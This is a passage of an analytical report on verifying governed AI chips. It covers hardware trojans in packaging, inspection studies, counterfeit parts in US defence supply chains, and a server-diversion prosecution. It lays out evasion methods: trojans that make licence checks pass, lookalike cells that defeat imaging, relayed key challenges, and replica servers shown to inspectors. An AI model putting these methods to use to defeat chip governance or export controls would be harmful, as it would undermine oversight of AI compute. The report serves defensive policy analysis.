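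Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August against building in any kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and a proposed American law does not show that chips already on sale contain one. But Nvidia could not prove its denial either, because outsiders cannot fully inspect its proprietary firmware. The denial was also narrower than the suspicion. It covered remote access and control, which might not include a chip that only reports its location. It also covered only Nvidia's chips, not the boards and servers that other companies build around them or what happens to that hardware in transit.

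Hardware-enforced licensing would make the next such exchange harder for Nvidia. A Chinese buyer could fairly say that a chip that stops working without a licence from a US regulator has a kill switch. Nvidia could no longer say that nobody outside China had control over the chip. It would have to show exactly what that control could do, and that the chip allowed no other outside control.

### Two parties with opposite fears

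The verifier fears an implant that disables the rule, and the owner fears one that spies or shuts the machine down. Both want to know whether the board matches its design, so they could inspect it together. But an inspection that satisfies one may do little to reassure the other, because they are looking for different things.

The verifier mainly needs to rule out implants in a large part of the cluster. If an owner had altered 125 of the 1,250 servers, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But the owner may have to worry about a single spying device in the server that holds its most valuable model, and the same sample would include that server only 2.4% of the time. The chances of detection are lower in both cases, because an inspector won't recognise every implant.

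The owner has other ways to guard against an implant that steals data. The data has to leave the building, so the owner can monitor outgoing traffic or disconnect the cluster from the internet. FIREWALK had a radio link to get around such measures, though shielding or a radio survey might counter it. An implant that disables a rule doesn't need to send anything, so the verifier cannot find it by watching the network.

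The owner also benefits from having the hardware, and can install an implant after the inspector leaves. Securing the delivery route therefore solves only a small part of the verifier's problem.

The governance mechanism can itself look like a spying implant. An outsider controls it, it sends messages the owner cannot forge, and it may be able to stop the chip. The owner cannot tell truly random numbers from encrypted secrets, and the 10 kB of random-looking data in each licence request under Petrie's 2025 design could hold over 300 encryption keys of 32 bytes each. An owner would have good reason to ask how the chip generates those numbers. Shorter messages in a fixed format, which the owner could record and delay but not alter, would leave less room for hidden data.

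Open designs, like the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed, would let both sides check what the mechanism is meant to do. They could then check that the delivered hardware matches the design by jointly taking apart servers picked at random from each shipment. At $30,000 a GPU, destroying ten eight-GPU servers would cost at least $2.4 million, or about 0.8% of the price of the GPUs in the whole cluster, which would be affordable under a treaty. However, these inspections would require each side to let the other study the boards closely, which could help either of them design a better implant. They would also work poorly for detecting changes inside a chip's package, where a trojan can sit beside the die without altering the board.

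## Hardware trojans added during packaging and assembly

Inspectors can't see a trojan inside a chip's package the way they can see a circuit board, because it sits under a lid and a heat sink. Opening the package to look for it usually destroys the chip.

Engineers describe a hardware trojan by its trigger, its effect and the stage at which it was inserted. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, such as a date or a particular input, though some trojans are always active. On a governed chip, the trojan could disable a licence check, leak a signing key or pass false readings to a meter. The stage of insertion determines who could have added the trojan and which inspections might still find it.

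A rare trigger hides a trojan from ordinary testing. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022) describes a trojan in a chiplet (one of several small dies that share a package) that acts only when a particular memory address appears. If the trigger were a single 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion a second might need 585 years to find it. The chip's owner would have to learn the trigger from whoever inserted the trojan in order to benefit from it.

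### From wafer to server

Packaging combines several pieces of silicon into one chip. A foundry makes GPU dies on a silicon wafer and tests them, while a memory maker stacks memory dies on a base die that contains control circuits. A packager then mounts a GPU die and several memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. (This interposer is a normal part of the chip, unlike the bus interposers that attackers fit to boards.) The interposer goes on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board. The packager also adds small components that steady the power supply, and tests the finished chip.

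TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes and packages the H100's die. Other chips go to specialist assembly and test firms, most of them outside the United States, according to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023).

| Step | Who usually does it | What an attacker might alter | Knowledge needed | Possible effect on a governed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the die | Foundry | Logic in the layout | Which circuits perform the check | A licence check that always passes |
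| Making memory stacks | Memory maker | Control circuits in the base die | How the GPU uses its memory | Leaked or altered data, including any keys or counts stored there |
| Making the interposer | Foundry or packager | Wiring between dies, or added circuits | What each wire carries | False readings to a meter on another die |
| Assembling the package | Packager | An extra die or an altered component | The power and signal connections | Glitches during a check |
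| Testing and loading keys | Packager, test firm or chipmaker | Test results, debug settings, copies of keys | The test program and key-loading process | Altered chips that pass, or stolen keys |
| Assembling the board | Contract manufacturer | Board implants | The board design | Blocked or altered messages |

Altering a test result or copying a key could help hide a trojan or make one unnecessary, though neither is itself a trojan. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (NIST, 2025), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues call testing a critical stage for this reason.

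They also state that an attacker can insert a trojan into the die itself only before packaging. A packager who receives finished dies therefore cannot rewrite a licence check, but can add an extra component that acts on the die from outside, through its power supply or connections. Xi, Khan and colleagues call this a package-level trojan in *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*.

How much a packager could achieve depends on where the chipmaker puts the governance function. If the rule, its keys and its meter are all on the GPU die, the packager could only cause glitches or leak information. If the meter is on a separate die, a trojan in the wiring between the two dies could give it false readings. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) warns that security monitors can fail in this way if someone compromises their interfaces during manufacture. The guarantee processor that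 Petrie and colleagues proposed would also be separate from the AI chip. Ansari considers it easier to protect physically than security blocks spread across a die, but calls it a single point of failure. Like an implant on the board, a trojan between the guarantee processor and the AI chip could block signed messages but not forge them.

### Simulations, prototypes and the lack of a field case

Nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan added during packaging or assembly in a commercial product. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites documented backdoors in a military-grade configurable chip and in secure boot modules, but does not attribute either to a packager. It also acknowledges that there have been no widespread reports of trojans in AI accelerators. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such trojans don't exist, because few people take finished packages apart to look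 for them.

Most of the attacks in the research literature are simulations or designs. Many assume a package with dies from several suppliers, some of them untrusted, which is the situation *SAFE-SiP* (2025) describes. But *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) points out that in nearly all of today's systems, one company designs the chiplets and another makes them. The memory stacks in an AI chip are a partial exception because they come from a separate memory maker.

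One group of simulated attacks targets the messages that keep several processors' copies of shared memory consistent. The protocol for these messages does not check whether the sender has permission to use the memory. According to Williams and colleagues, a trojan in one chiplet can forge a sequence of them and overwrite another chiplet's data while the system appears to work normally. Such an attack could alter a usage count in shared memory, but not one that never leaves the GPU die.

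*Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chiplet with an antenna that picks up electromagnetic signals from its neighbour. In the simulation, the signals revealed information about the neighbour's activity, which in principle could expose an encryption key. The target was a tiny encryption circuit with an 8-bit key, in a manufacturing technology more than 20 years old. A real key has at least 128 bits, and thousands of other circuits would add noise. An AI accelerator also has little need for a radio chiplet, the kind of part that could disguise such an antenna.

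Amgain and colleagues' design is closer to AI hardware, though they consider only custom accelerators and exclude GPUs. They split the attack between an AI model and the chip that runs it. When a chosen pattern appears in an image, a slightly altered model produces an unusually high internal value, which triggers the trojan to change the model's answer. The attack worked every time on three standard sets of test images. Because the model detects the pattern, the trojan can add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. This split would also suit a dishonest owner of a governed chip, who controls the software and could use it to send the trigger.

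Defenders have not found a reliable way to keep trojans out of the spare space in a die. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. Here too, the altered chips existed only as designs.

Williams and colleagues propose putting the root of trust in the interposer. Most interposers contain only wiring, but a trusted factory could use older, cheaper technology to make one with circuits that check each memory request between dies. In a 64-core processor design, these checks reduced performance by about 4% on average. The reduction could be different for an AI chip, which moves far more data to and from memory. The checks would also miss an altered licence check inside the GPU die, because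 its result does not have to cross the interposer.

### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

The best test of whether inspectors can find a trojan in a die is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023). They had four chips from successive manufacturing generations, along with the design files. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so a red team made ten small changes to each chip's design files at random positions. Each change either put a logic cell (a small standard circuit) where the design had only filler, or replaced one logic cell with another. A blue team then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing where they were.

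To see the cells, the blue team milled away the back of each chip, chemically etched off the remaining silicon and took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software then matched each cell in the pictures to the design file.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Area imaged | Imaging time | Software time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 2 hours |
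| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 hours |

All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* suggests that a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would improve the results.

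Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalysed the same pictures with better software and found every change, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. They also showed that the random changes had been an easy test, because some cells look the same from the back as cells that do the opposite job. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of connections. An attacker who chose replacements from these pairs could evade this kind of inspection, however good the software.

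Dorschel and colleagues then designed such a trojan for a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor treat all software as fully trusted. On a governed chip, a similar change might make a licence check always pass. The team simulated complete layouts but did not manufacture them. Their trojan was always on, so anyone who tested the permission check would notice it. Hiding it behind a trigger would take many more cells. Designers can also keep the lookalike cells out of sensitive circuits with little overhead.

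Imaging a whole AI chip would take far longer. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, and at the pace of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image it. The scan would also produce roughly 300,000 false alarms, which would take one person another two and a half working years to check at a minute each. The H100's smaller features would also need sharper pictures, which take longer to capture. In a table in the University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021), the time to image a chip 1.5 millimetres square ranges from two minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the settings.

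An inspector could save most of that time by imaging only the security circuits. A block the size of Caliptra would cover about a third of a square millimetre at the H100's average density, and imaging it at the same pace would take about 13 hours. This favours keeping the governance function in one compact block, since the inspector would have to search most of the die to check Petrie's thousands of scattered blocks. However, a trojan elsewhere on the die could still interfere with the compact block's power or connections.

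### Inspecting the whole package

Puschner and colleagues examined only the lowest layer of the die, where the logic cells are. Their method would not find an altered interposer, an extra component in the substrate, or a change confined to the wiring above the cells.

A similar test of a package would need the design files for every part, including the memory maker's base die, whose files the GPU's designer may not have. The red team would have to add, remove and reroute parts in those files or in real packages. The blue team would need X-rays to find components and larger wiring, and an electron microscope for the finest details. As with boards, it would also have to examine several untampered packages to learn which differences are normal. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a complete AI accelerator.

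**X-ray tomography** combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture without opening the package. It works well for finding an extra die or a missing connection. Xi and colleagues consider ordinary two-dimensional X-rays inadequate for packages with many layers, and warn that X-rays can corrupt data stored in memory. Seeing individual logic cells would require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Ultrasound is quicker, taking minutes for a chip a few centimetres across, but it images only a shallow layer and requires putting the chip in liquid.

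**Power and timing fingerprints** compare a chip's electricity use or signal delays with those of a trusted chip. They need no imaging, but trojan-free chips also differ from one another. If two such chips can differ in power use by 5%, a trojan that adds 0.01% won't stand out, because its effect is 500 times smaller. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the chips themselves vary.

**Electrical tests between dies** look for smaller, more local effects. In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) made one die draw current in rapid pulses and used sensors on the same die to measure how the shared power wiring responded. Added circuits and wires alter this response even when inactive. On a commercial chip with three programmable dies and stacked memory, the method distinguished between 129 and 133 connections through the interposer and detected a dormant trojan on a neighbouring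 die.

That is a working prototype, but Monfared and colleagues imitated the tampering by reprogramming the chip rather than physically altering the package. A governed GPU could run a similar test each time it starts and include the result in its attestation report. The test would first have to distinguish tampering from the effects of heat and ageing, and the verifier would need a trustworthy reference fingerprint.

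### The reference-sample problem

All these methods compare a chip with something the inspector already trusts. Xi and colleagues note that a known authentic sample, or "golden sample", is often difficult or impossible to obtain. A chip straight from the factory does not qualify as one, because it may contain the same trojan as the other chips.

A design file avoids that problem only if the design itself contains no trojan. Puschner and colleagues assume this and look for changes made during manufacture or transport. A verifier who distrusts the designer would need to review the design before using it as a reference.

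Another approach is to compare parts that different companies designed. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (Shayan, Basu and Karri, 2020) proposes using several chiplets that do the same job in different ways, so that a trojan in one produces a mismatch. The paper tests the idea on a programmable chip with an interposer. Duplicating a whole GPU this way would be far too expensive, but it might be affordable for a small licence check or meter.

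An inspector could also create a reference sample by measuring several chips electrically and then destroying them for imaging. If the images match an approved design, the earlier measurements become the standard for the remaining chips. That standard would be only as reliable as the imaging, which can miss the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found.

A verifier needs to check a few chips destructively against the design and all the others non-destructively against those few, because an attacker can choose how many chips to alter. If every chip contains the trojan, they all match one another, and only a comparison with the design reveals it. If only a few contain it, the chips that the verifier destroys may all be clean. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask (the template for a chip's layers) to put a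 trojan in a small part of a batch.

### One change, many chips

Ansari ranks supply-chain compromise above laboratory attacks because one change can affect a whole production run. In the cost formula *F* + *cn*, the per-chip cost *c* of an altered layout is almost zero, since the foundry copies the change along with everything else. An extra component in the package has a higher *c* because someone has to buy it and fit it to every chip, although on an automated assembly line that may cost only a few dollars per chip.

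The two attacks also need different numbers of people. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person with access to the layout files could replace cells without anyone else at the foundry knowing. But that person would need to know which of billions of transistors belong to the licence check. Rekhi and colleagues rate a malicious designer as a greater trojan risk than a malicious manufacturer, partly because the designer has this knowledge. On their ten-point scale, which ranks threats but does not measure how far apart they are, removing the designer from a group of conspirators lowers the threat to 6, while removing the manufacturer lowers it only to 8.

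A package-level trojan would probably involve more people, because someone has to order the component, change the assembly instructions and get the result past X-ray inspection and final testing. If ten people knew about it and each had a 5% chance of revealing it during the chip's life, the chance of exposure would be about 40%, compared with 5% if only one person knew.

A trojan in every chip is also more likely to be discovered. An H100 altered in a laboratory may be the only one affected, but finding a factory trojan in one chip makes the whole run suspect. Inspectors would then know where to look in the other chips, and the attacker could not remove the evidence from those already sold. Altering only part of the run lowers the risk that a sample will reveal the trojan, but it frees fewer chips and requires separate masks or assembly instructions, which more people might notice.

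Discovering a trojan would create problems for the verifier too, because no update can remove it from silicon. If the trojan disabled a licence check, the verifier would have to replace the chips, rely on inspections or accept that the licensing rule no longer held.

Ansari's ranking is therefore most convincing for changes to the die, where one well-informed insider might free an entire production run. Packagers have less access to a rule on the die, and their additions are easier to see. A state that wanted to free chips it already owned would probably try firmware flaws and glitching first, since neither requires a factory insider.

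## Counterfeit parts in US defence supply chains

A counterfeit part is one whose origin, type, age or condition someone has misrepresented, usually to sell a cheap part at the price of a better one. It need not contain a trojan. Congress, auditors and prosecutors have documented how such parts reach the US military. A verifier of governed chips would similarly need to determine whether hardware matches its label and paperwork.

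### Six kinds of counterfeit

Many of the chips in the defence cases were old or simple parts with no keys. A governed chip would have a key, so the table also shows whether a fresh challenge to that key would expose the fraud.

| Kind | What the buyer gets | Would a fresh challenge expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part sold as new | No, because the chip has its own genuine key |
| Re-marked | A part with a false label, such as a faster speed or a later date | Yes, if the chip's certificate names the model and grade |
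| Overproduced | A part the factory made beyond the number its customer ordered | Yes, unless the factory also gave it a certified key |
| Rejected | A part that failed the maker's tests and should have gone to scrap | Only if the maker withholds keys from failed parts |
| Cloned | A copy from an unauthorised maker | Yes, unless the copier has a stolen key |
| Falsely documented | A part with forged test results or papers of origin | No, if the part has a genuine key |

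One part can fall under several headings, since a seller who recycles a chip usually re-marks it too.

Overproduction would worry a verifier most, because the extra chips work properly and aren't on any register. A maker that knows its own output can sometimes spot the problem. The connector maker Omnetics found distributors in China offering more of its product than it had ever made, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* for ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts. The excess could have been clones or overproduced parts, or the distributors may have been offering parts they didn't have.

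### From scrap to a Navy helicopter

Senator Carl Levin told a November 2011 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), how scrapped chips are made to look new. Discarded electronics from the United States and elsewhere arrive in Chinese cities such as Shantou. Workers take the boards apart by hand, sometimes wash the chips in dirty river water, and dry them on the pavement. They sand off the old markings, recoat the surface to hide the scratches, and print new markings. The chips then look new to the naked eye and are sold in Shenzhen's markets or online.

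The committee had asked several large defence contractors and test companies to list the suspect parts they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering more than a million parts, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Committee staff traced about 100 of the cases back through the supply chain. More than 70% led to China, and most of the others to known resale points in Britain and Canada. The committee published its full findings in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*.

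One of the traced cases involved transistors in a night-vision and targeting system for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter:

1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold the transistors to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts in April 2008.
4. Thomson sent them to Technology Conservation Group (TCG), which both recycles and distributes electronics, in 72 pounds of "e-scrap".
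5. TCG thought they were in their original packaging and sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010.
6. Texas Spectrum supplied filters containing them to Raytheon, which built the filters into three systems for the Navy. One went to a ship in the Pacific.

TCG later offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, and both refused them because of their condition. A laboratory working for one customer identified the parts as suspect counterfeits and told TCG, but TCG did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon found out only when the Senate investigators contacted it. Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, said it believed it had not made them.

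Two companies had rejected the lot on sight while other parts from it were on their way to the Navy. This was mostly a failure of communication, because each company dealt only with its direct supplier and customer.

### Sixteen undercover purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a fictitious company with an invented owner, staff and website to test the market. According to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the company applied to join three online trading platforms for military-grade parts. Two admitted it, and none of the three contacted its references.

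GAO then bought 16 parts from vendors in China, and none was legitimate. Seven were obsolete or rare, and five had date codes later than the maker's last production date. An independent laboratory judged all 12 to be suspect counterfeits. The other four had invented part numbers, and four sellers supplied parts to match them.

The laboratory's results for the seven obsolete parts show the risk of relying on one test. Visual inspection caught all seven, opening the package caught six, and an electron microscope caught five. X-ray imaging caught only two, and all seven passed a solderability test.

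GAO cautioned that its purchases could not show how common counterfeits are. It had asked for parts that were hard or impossible to obtain legitimately, and chose among the cheapest offers. The results show that a buyer who shopped this way could easily receive no genuine parts.

### How section 818 changed buying

Congress responded in December 2011 with section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012, before either investigation had published its final report. Among other things, section 818 stopped certain contractors from charging the government for repairs due to counterfeit or suspect parts, with limited exceptions. Taxpayers had paid nearly $2.7 million for one such repair after the Missile Defense Agency learned in 2010 that some of its missile computers contained suspect memory chips.

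The Defense Department turned the act into purchasing rules, the DFARS. DFARS's *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023) sets an order in which a contractor must look for a part:

1. If the part is in production or in authorised stock, the contractor must buy it from the maker, an authorised supplier, or a seller that gets its parts only from them.
2. If not, the contractor may use a supplier that it has vetted under industry standards. The contractor is then responsible for the part's authenticity, and the government can review its choice of supplier.
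3. If neither can supply the part, or the contractor cannot confirm that it is new, the contractor must notify the government, test the part and keep the results.

Contractors that are neither the maker nor an authorised supplier must also trace each part back to its maker, or test it if they cannot. They must pass these duties on to their subcontractors. DFARS's *246.870-2 Policy* also requires contractors subject to federal cost accounting standards to have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. The system must cover twelve areas, including staff training, quarantine of suspect parts and control of obsolete parts. DoD can withhold payments from a contractor that lacks an acceptable system. Its *Class Deviation*, which took effect in February 2026 as part of a wider rewrite of procurement rules, kept this policy almost word for word.

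The detailed methods come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The department adopted SAE's AS5553 standard in 2009, and other standards govern purchases from individual suppliers, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016). These standards all favour buying from the maker or an authorised supplier where possible.

| Measure | What a buyer does differently |
|---|---|
| Section 818's cost rule | Treats a cheap part of uncertain origin as a possible expense, since the buyer may have to pay to replace it |
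| DFARS order of sources | Passes over a cheaper broker when an authorised supplier has the part |
| Reporting duty | Warns others through a shared database within 60 days instead of quietly returning the parts |
| AS5553, for companies that build systems | Rates sources of supply by risk before ordering |
| AS6081, for distributors | Expects an independent distributor to have its own procedures for avoiding and detecting fakes |
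| AS6171, for testing | Orders tests under a common standard instead of accepting a seller's word that parts are "tested" |

The testing standard, AS6171, is still changing. CALCE's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) included a course on the standard's 2026 updates.

These rules are strongest for parts still in production. Of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025, 60% were obsolete, and many of those have no authorised source. Another 36% were still in production, and many of their buyers could probably have avoided the risk by waiting or paying more to buy from an authorised supplier.

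### Why reports do not measure prevalence

The shared database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), received just over 250 reports of suspect counterfeits in fiscal year 2011, about 125 in 2012, and around 50 or fewer in each of the next three years, according to Defense News (2016). Officials told GAO that attention from Congress had increased the early numbers and that better purchasing partly explained the later fall.

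In newer figures from the wider industry, ERAI recorded 1,055 suspect or substandard parts in 2024, the most since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. It recorded 748 in 2025, a fall of 29%, but the 2024 total included 248 parts that the US government reported in a single batch. Without that batch, the fall was about 7%. About 31% of the parts reported in 2025 were substandard but not suspected counterfeits.

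Neither series measures how common counterfeits are. If buyers purchase *N* lots, a share *p* of them is counterfeit, buyers detect a share *d* of those, and they report a share *r* of what they detect, the number of reports is

*R* = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*.

A fall in *R* could mean fewer counterfeits, but it could also mean better fakes, less testing or less willingness to report. If *p* doubled while *r* halved, the count would not change.

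Counts of counterfeit cases from 2008 to 2010 vary widely. A Commerce Department survey of 387 organisations recorded 9,356 counterfeit incidents in 2008. The Senate committee's smaller group of companies reported 1,800 cases over the following two years, while GIDEP received 271 reports in that period, according to The Express Tribune. Counts also depend on the unit, since the committee's cases averaged more than 550 parts each.

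GAO found gaps in the reporting of counterfeit parts even after it became compulsory for defence agencies in 2013 and for contractors in 2014. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies most of the military's repair parts, required much stronger evidence than the Navy before it filed a report. Agencies also usually restricted their reports to government readers, so companies buying the same parts did not see the warnings. A further rule (Federal Register, 2019) added the reporting duty to the general federal purchasing regulations.

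Global semiconductor sales grew by more than 25% in 2025, while ERAI's count fell. Akhoundov suggests that AI components, which accounted for about 35% of that growth, are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated. This explanation is plausible for clones but less so for used or misdescribed equipment. Supermicro was among the brands that first appeared in ERAI's reports in 2025, although ERAI did not identify the products.

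### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Prosecutions better show how large a single operation can become. Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment through at least 19 companies and about 25 online storefronts. His companies took in more than $100 million. A judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison in May 2024 (*CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison*, U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2024).

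The devices were mostly older or cheaper Cisco models that counterfeiters in China had altered to pass as new and more expensive ones. Tens of thousands entered the United States. Investigators found many in sensitive military systems, including some that supported the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters. The case shows that counterfeits still reached the armed forces after section 818. Prosecutors did not explain how the military had bought the devices, so the case does not show which rule failed.

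Warnings and seizures did not stop Aksoy. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and his suppliers responded by splitting deliveries into smaller parcels. Cisco sent him seven letters demanding that he stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents.

The counterfeiters had also added components to some devices to bypass Cisco's software licence check and hardware authentication. An owner trying to evade the controls on a governed chip would want to do something close to this, and the counterfeiters did it commercially. The 1,156 devices agents seized from Aksoy's warehouse in 2021 had a retail value of just over $7 million, or about $6,000 each, a fraction of the price of a data-centre GPU. But prosecutors did not describe how strong Cisco's checks were, and a check on the GPU's own die should be harder to bypass with an added component.

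### How many parts to test

Buyers cannot test every part, partly because some of the best tests destroy it. If a share *p* of a large lot is bad and the buyer picks *n* parts at random, the chance of finding at least one bad part is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of bad parts | Chance with 100 tests | Chance with 300 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 29 |
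| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The size of the lot hardly affects how many parts a buyer must test, as long as the lot is much larger than the sample. If 300 sampled parts all pass, the buyer can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the lot is bad, but a lot of 100,000 could still contain almost 1,000 bad parts.

The table's figures are for a test that detects every bad part. Among the suspect counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one. The others presumably had no electrical result, so about two-thirds of those with a result had passed. The true pass rate may be higher, because companies often leave out of their reports to ERAI the tests that a part passed. If a third of bad parts fail a test, 300 tests of a lot with 1% bad parts have a 63% chance of finding one, and the buyer needs about 900 tests for a 95% chance.

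Bad parts may also be clustered within a lot. GAO's laboratory found different dies in parts a vendor had advertised as a single lot, which suggests the vendor had mixed parts from several sources. A buyer should therefore sample every tray or reel, because a sample from the top of one box reveals little about the others.

If the seller chooses the sample, the formula no longer applies. A seller with 9,900 good parts and 100 bad ones can hand over 300 good ones every time, and testing 3,000 would not help. The buyer has to choose at random from the whole lot, after the seller has delivered it.

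The same problem arises if the seller learns the choice in advance. Suppose the owner of 10,000 altered chips knows a day ahead which 300 positions an inspector will visit. If the inspector does not check each chip's identity, the owner needs only 300 unaltered chips to pass every inspection.

### Plant DNA and the SHIELD chiplet

Marking each part could reduce the need for testing. In November 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency began requiring suppliers to mark microcircuits with plant DNA, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking*. A laboratory can later identify the DNA, which a counterfeiter would find hard to copy.

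Suppliers disliked the DNA marking requirement. Those authorised by the original makers already had genuine parts, and a column in Military Embedded Systems asked whether the marking was a "money pit". In December 2014 the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) stopped asking suppliers for marked parts and began marking them at its own laboratory in Ohio, partly to reduce costs, according to Circuits Assembly. DLA later reported more than 700,000 marked microcircuits in circulation. It has since asked companies for technologies that match or improve on DNA marking.

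The ink shows who marked a part, but not whether the part is genuine. If DLA's tests miss a counterfeit, the laboratory gives it a real mark. The mark can still help trace a bad part to the vendor that sold it, even after the packaging is gone.

In 2014 the US military research agency DARPA launched SHIELD, a programme to develop a chiplet about a tenth of a millimetre across that a maker could put inside a part's package. A handheld reader would power the chiplet and send it a challenge, which the chiplet would respond to using a secret key. Sensors on the chiplet would reveal attempts to tamper with it. The chiplet would have no electrical connection to the part, so makers could add it without redesigning the part.

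That separation was also a limitation, because the key would authenticate the chiplet and not the die beside it. The external roots of trust in Nvidia's switch trays have a similar weakness. DLA's request for alternatives to DNA ink suggests SHIELD did not become a standard replacement for it. A separate chiplet would add little to an AI chip, which has room for a key on its own die.

### When the buyer is the one cheating

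Defence rules are written for buyers who want genuine parts. The owner of a governed chip may prefer an altered one, and would then seek out the brokers that DFARS directs contractors to avoid. Sourcing rules can still bind the maker and its distributors. If these companies record the first buyer of every chip, the verifier at least knows how many chips exist and where each one went first. Accrediting suppliers would protect the supply chain up to delivery, but would not affect what the owner does afterwards.

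The verifier also cannot rely on customer complaints to reveal tampering. L-3 Display Systems discovered counterfeit memory chips in its aircraft displays after their failure rate rose from 8.5% to 27%. An AI chip with a disabled licence check would cause its owner no such trouble, so the owner would have no reason to complain.

Reporting can still work if it does not depend on the hardware's owner. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied about 80% of ERAI's reports in 2025, and ERAI keeps their names confidential. Resellers and repair workshops could report altered GPUs in the same way. They would need some protection or reward because reporting might lose them a customer, whereas a distributor that reports a bad part helps protect its own trade.

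Testing still works if the verifier chooses the chips and runs the tests. The verifier can also check far more chips than a defence buyer could, because challenging a chip's key is quick and does no damage. Destroying 300 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, while challenging all 10,000 in a cluster would cost very little. But an owner could relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere.

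Financial liability also has to work differently for a dishonest owner than for a deceived contractor. Section 818 makes a deceived contractor pay for carelessness, which gives the contractor a reason to look for fakes. A dishonest owner already knows about the alteration and will weigh the gain against the risk of being caught. If removing a rule is worth $10,000 per chip and the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must be above $50,000 per chip for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. For a smuggler beyond the regulator's reach, the chance of paying may be so close to zero that no fine would be large enough.

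Scrap needs more attention than defence buyers gave it. The SH-60B transistors left one company as scrap, and the next company passed them on as new parts. Governed GPUs could return to use in the same way. The requirement to return failed GPUs to the maker or destroy them in front of a witness should therefore also cover working GPUs that an owner retires.

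## Dummy servers and false serial numbers

An owner can also evade a rule without altering any chip, by showing the verifier the wrong hardware. US prosecutors allege that in 2025 people linked to Supermicro sent servers with restricted Nvidia GPUs to China and left thousands of non-working replicas in Southeast Asia for inspectors to find. Those GPUs carried no governance rule, but the same method could deceive an inspector checking governed chips.

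### The case against Liaw, Chang and Sun

An indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. The case is unrelated to the 2018 claims about spy chips.

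The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme:

1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers, supposedly for its own use.
2. Supermicro sent the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

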